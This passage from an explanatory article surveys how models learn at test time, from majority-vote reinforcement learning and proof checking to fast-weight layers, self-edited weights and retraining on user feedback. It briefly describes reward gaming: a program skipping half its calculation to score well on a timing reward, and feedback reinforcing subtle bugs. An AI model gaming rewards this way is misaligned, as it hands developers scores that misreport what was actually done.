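That explanation is incomplete. If one of 16 answers is right, two share the same mistake, and the other 13 are each wrong in a different way, the vote picks the shared mistake. Thirteen of the 16 rewards (81%) are correct, but GRPO gives each of the two mistaken answers an advantage of +2.65 and the right one −0.38, so the update makes only wrong answers more probable on this question. The improvement must come from elsewhere, presumably from questions where the vote was right and from habits that carry over between questions.

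Some of those habits may have little to do with harder reasoning. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller share than of the medium ones. It wrote more than 2,300 tokens per easy problem, and the limit was 3,072. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems and wrote about 620 tokens on each. The model probably already knew how to solve many of them but needed to learn to finish its answers. The gain on the hardest problems was much smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

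The danger is greatest when many answers share one mistake. In the earlier example of a question that a model often misreads in the same way, voting at inference gives one wrong answer. TTRL also rewards the misreading, which makes it more common and increases its majority in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and uses an outside tool to check answers before they count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a popular answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise relies more on ruling out answers that look wrong. Neither approach lets a developer know in advance which votes to trust. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

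### Rewards from a proof checker or a stopwatch

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, has a much better source of rewards. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and some solutions took days.

The system spent much of that time training. To get successes to learn from, it generated many variants of the contest problem, such as special cases and simplified versions, and tried to prove or disprove them. Lean checked the attempts, and the system updated its weights using the successful proofs. Solving one variant could make the next one easier, until the system could prove the original problem.

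Lean checks proofs instead of counting votes, so a mistake cannot earn a reward just by being common. The weak point is the translation of the problem into Lean. If the translation omits a condition, the system can earn a full reward for proving the wrong statement.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single open problem in research or engineering. Nobody knows the best solution, but software can score an attempt, for instance by timing a program on a GPU. The aim is to find one excellent solution rather than the good average performance developers usually want from training, and it does not matter if the weights are useless for anything else afterward.

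A reward based on running time is easy to game. A program that skips half the calculation runs fast, and if the tests don't detect this, the updates will train the model to skip it. The researchers sensibly had outside experts review their results, since the reward was only a number.

### Networks with fast-changing internal weights

In the methods so far, an optimizer acts on the model from outside. Some newer architectures build the update into the forward pass. In a test-time-training layer, the memory that a recurrent network carries from token to token is itself a small model with weights W. For every token, the layer computes a key k and a value v, and takes a gradient step that makes W better at producing v from k:

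W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

The layer reads from the memory by multiplying W by a query. If W is a single number starting at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and a token has k = 1 and v = 3, the first update raises W to 1.5. If the same pair comes up again, W rises to 2.25, a step half as large because the error was half as large. A transformer's key-value cache would have stored the pair twice and grown each time, while W takes up the same space however long the text is. The drawback is that storing new pairs can make the recall of old ones less accurate.

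The designers call this learning because the update is a gradient step on a loss. But the matrices that compute k, v and the query stay fixed, and W normally starts over with each new text. Like any other activation, W depends on the input and doesn't persist afterward. People call it a "fast weight" because it multiplies a query the way a weight would.

The slot-machine network in the previous section updates its memory by the rule h ← 0.9h + 0.1r. This is the same as h ← h − 0.1(h − r), which is one gradient step on the loss ½(h − r)² with a learning rate of 0.1. So if a test-time-training layer's update during a forward pass counts as learning, the update to this two-number memory does too.

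Google's Titans architecture, from December 2024, puts a small memory network of this kind next to a larger core model. Transformer explains that the memory changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the core stays frozen. In the formula above, "surprising" means that the error Wk − v is large, which makes the step large.

Hope, a later Google prototype based on Titans, has parts that change at different speeds. The fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones learn more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. IBM reports that in Google's own comparisons, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer, and both Hope and Titans beat a test-time-training model at finding a detail hidden in a long text. Goodhart, the IBM architect, thinks the design could reduce interference with earlier learning but does not solve forgetting.

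### A model that edits a copy of its weights

All these updates use gradients. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to update weights without them in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace its stored weights. The software blocked gradients and optimizers. The model could request up to 20 test runs. It could use each run to compare its original and edited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds, or to inspect its activations.

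The model that did the editing ran on its original weights throughout a session, and its edits changed only a copy.

One session shows what an edit looks like. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the model's practice answers ran out of room, while 96% of the finished ones were right. The model compared its activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and computed the direction u in which they differed. It then changed two matrices in layer 8 by the formula

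W ← W − 0.05·uuᵀW

This reduces the layer's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. Earlier edits to later layers had mostly made the model worse, and it had dropped them. The layer 8 edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a gain barely distinguishable from chance.

The researchers then reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not see, and the software tested each finished edit on 256 of them before the model decided whether to submit it. Across eight sessions, the model withdrew or abandoned its edits five times and submitted them three times.

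| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | +0.5, possibly chance |
| 2 | Subtracted five times the output along a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 points | +4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 |

The unseen problems had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and the researchers chose the statistical test in advance. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance.

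Fan and colleagues also overstate their results when they say that the model "only gets better" from session to session. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another, and three independent results have a one in six chance of arriving in rising order. The check also ranked the edits badly. A developer who kept the edit that scored best on it would have chosen session 2 and missed the larger gain.

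The edits improved something fairly specific, the model's ability to stop once it had reached a result. The unedited model sometimes kept going, and in one answer it repeated the same sentence 549 times. After the session 8 edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. This is useful, but nothing suggests that the model learned new mathematics. The unseen problems came from the same pool as the practice problems, so the scores do not show how the edits affected the model's other abilities.

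Smaller models from the same family failed. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion-weight model broke its copy in every test and then withdrew its changes, and the 2-billion-weight model made no edit. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights.

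They had clearer success with deliberate damage. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to 0%. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and limited its extreme values, raising the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. This kind of fault was easier to find because the largest number in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one.

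Most people would call this a form of training, although the abstract describes it as "no gradients and no training". The model used no gradients, but it tried changes, compared their scores on graded problems and kept what scored well. Evolution strategies work in much the same way, except that their changes are random, whereas here the language model chose what to try next.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method from MIT that gives the model control over only part of how its weights are updated. The model writes its own study material from a new text and can choose settings for the training run, but ordinary gradient steps change the weights. Reinforcement learning rewards study material that improves the model's later performance. MIT News compares this to a student who writes study sheets and finds out which ones work. If the material contains an error, the model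 learns it too, unless the test afterward happens to reveal it.

### Products that retrain every few hours

Few products update a model within a session, but some retrain often enough to look as if they do. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described one such system in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program, and the user accepts the suggestion or ignores it. The company trains the model using these decisions as rewards and releases new versions several times a day.

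The model also has to learn from the reward when to show no suggestion. In the company's illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%.

Code completion suits this approach because users react within seconds, many times an hour. But a programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a subtle bug, and the reward will then favor similar bugs.

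Niu and colleagues use the term "training-time amortization" for systems that save signals from use and improve only through a separate training process. A coding assistant with a short release cycle still fits this definition. If a programmer rejects a suggestion and gets another five minutes later, both almost certainly come from the same weights. Later that day, a new version may behave slightly differently for everyone because of thousands of such decisions. The short cycle also leaves less time to test each version.

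### Every case by the four questions

| Method | What changes | What drives the change | How long it lasts | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on one picture | Shared layers | Loss on guessing the angle | One prediction | That picture |
| Online version | Shared layers | The same loss | Until later updates replace it | All later pictures |
| ARC adapters | A small set of extra weights | Loss on exercises made from the examples | One puzzle | That puzzle |
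| TTRL | Weights | Agreement with the majority | As long as someone keeps the weights | Everyone who uses them |
| AlphaProof on a contest problem | Weights | Lean's verdict on proofs of variants | The work on that problem | That problem |
| Learning to Discover at Test Time | Weights | A measured score, such as speed | The work on that problem | That problem |
| Test-time-training layers, Titans, Hope | Fast weights | A loss built into the forward pass | Usually one text | That text |
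| SEAL | Weights | Loss on study material the model wrote | Until someone restores the old weights | Everyone who uses the new ones |
| Self-edited weights | Chosen weights in a copy | Scores on practice problems; no gradient | Until someone restores the old weights | Everyone who uses the copy |
| Retraining on user feedback | Weights of a new version | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Until the next version | All users of that version |

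### Whether AI systems need to learn on the job

Most of these methods adapt a model to one task. Continual learning, in which a model keeps what it learns from months of varied work, is much harder. People in the industry disagree about whether AI systems need it.

Transformer reports that in June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast that it is a major obstacle.

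In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that reinforcement learning works well where a developer can run thousands of attempts in identical copies of an environment, as in programming. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times, and the result may take months. To become good at such work, a system would have to learn a lot from a few real experiences, which come up only after release. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to inference, which currently does little to improve the model.

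He also states the opposing case well. A new employee may need six months to become useful. If the record of those six months fit in the context, the model could use it at every step without any change to its weights. The high cost of training would also matter little, since a developer pays it once for billions of conversations.

An employee who reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would go through about 6 million in 125 working days. Transformer puts the longest context windows at 1 to 2 million tokens. This employee's cache would take up about 2 terabytes with the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, at 320 kilobytes per token. An adapter needs about as much memory as a short phone video, by Transformer's comparison. Better architectures can shrink the cache a great deal, and software can summarize old material, so the cache's size is an obstacle to keeping everything in context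 but doesn't prove it impossible.

A separate problem is that a model may not use so much context well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that performance may fall if developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark can also support the other side, since training on longer contexts would be an obvious remedy.

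Transformer quotes Amodei and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who are sometimes presented as disagreeing with Patel, on how difficult continual learning is rather than whether it is needed. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that it is easier than it seems. Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither remark describes the evidence, and both men work for a company that benefits from optimism about AI. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described the normal practice as training a model once and freezing it.

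Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, comes closer to saying that weight updates are unnecessary. He expects larger versions of current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. That claim is compatible with Patel's view of what such models would be unable to do.

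The experiments partly support both sides. On ARC, a model did far better when it took gradient steps on a handful of examples than when it only read them, which suggests that a model can fail to use helpful information in its context. But the experiment used a small model in 2024, each adapter lasted for only one puzzle, and the advantage shrank to 7 points on the more ordinary tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. A more direct test would give two copies of a strong model the same six months of work, one with the full record in its context and the other with updated weights, and then compare their performance in the seventh month. It would also need to measure what the second copy had forgotten.
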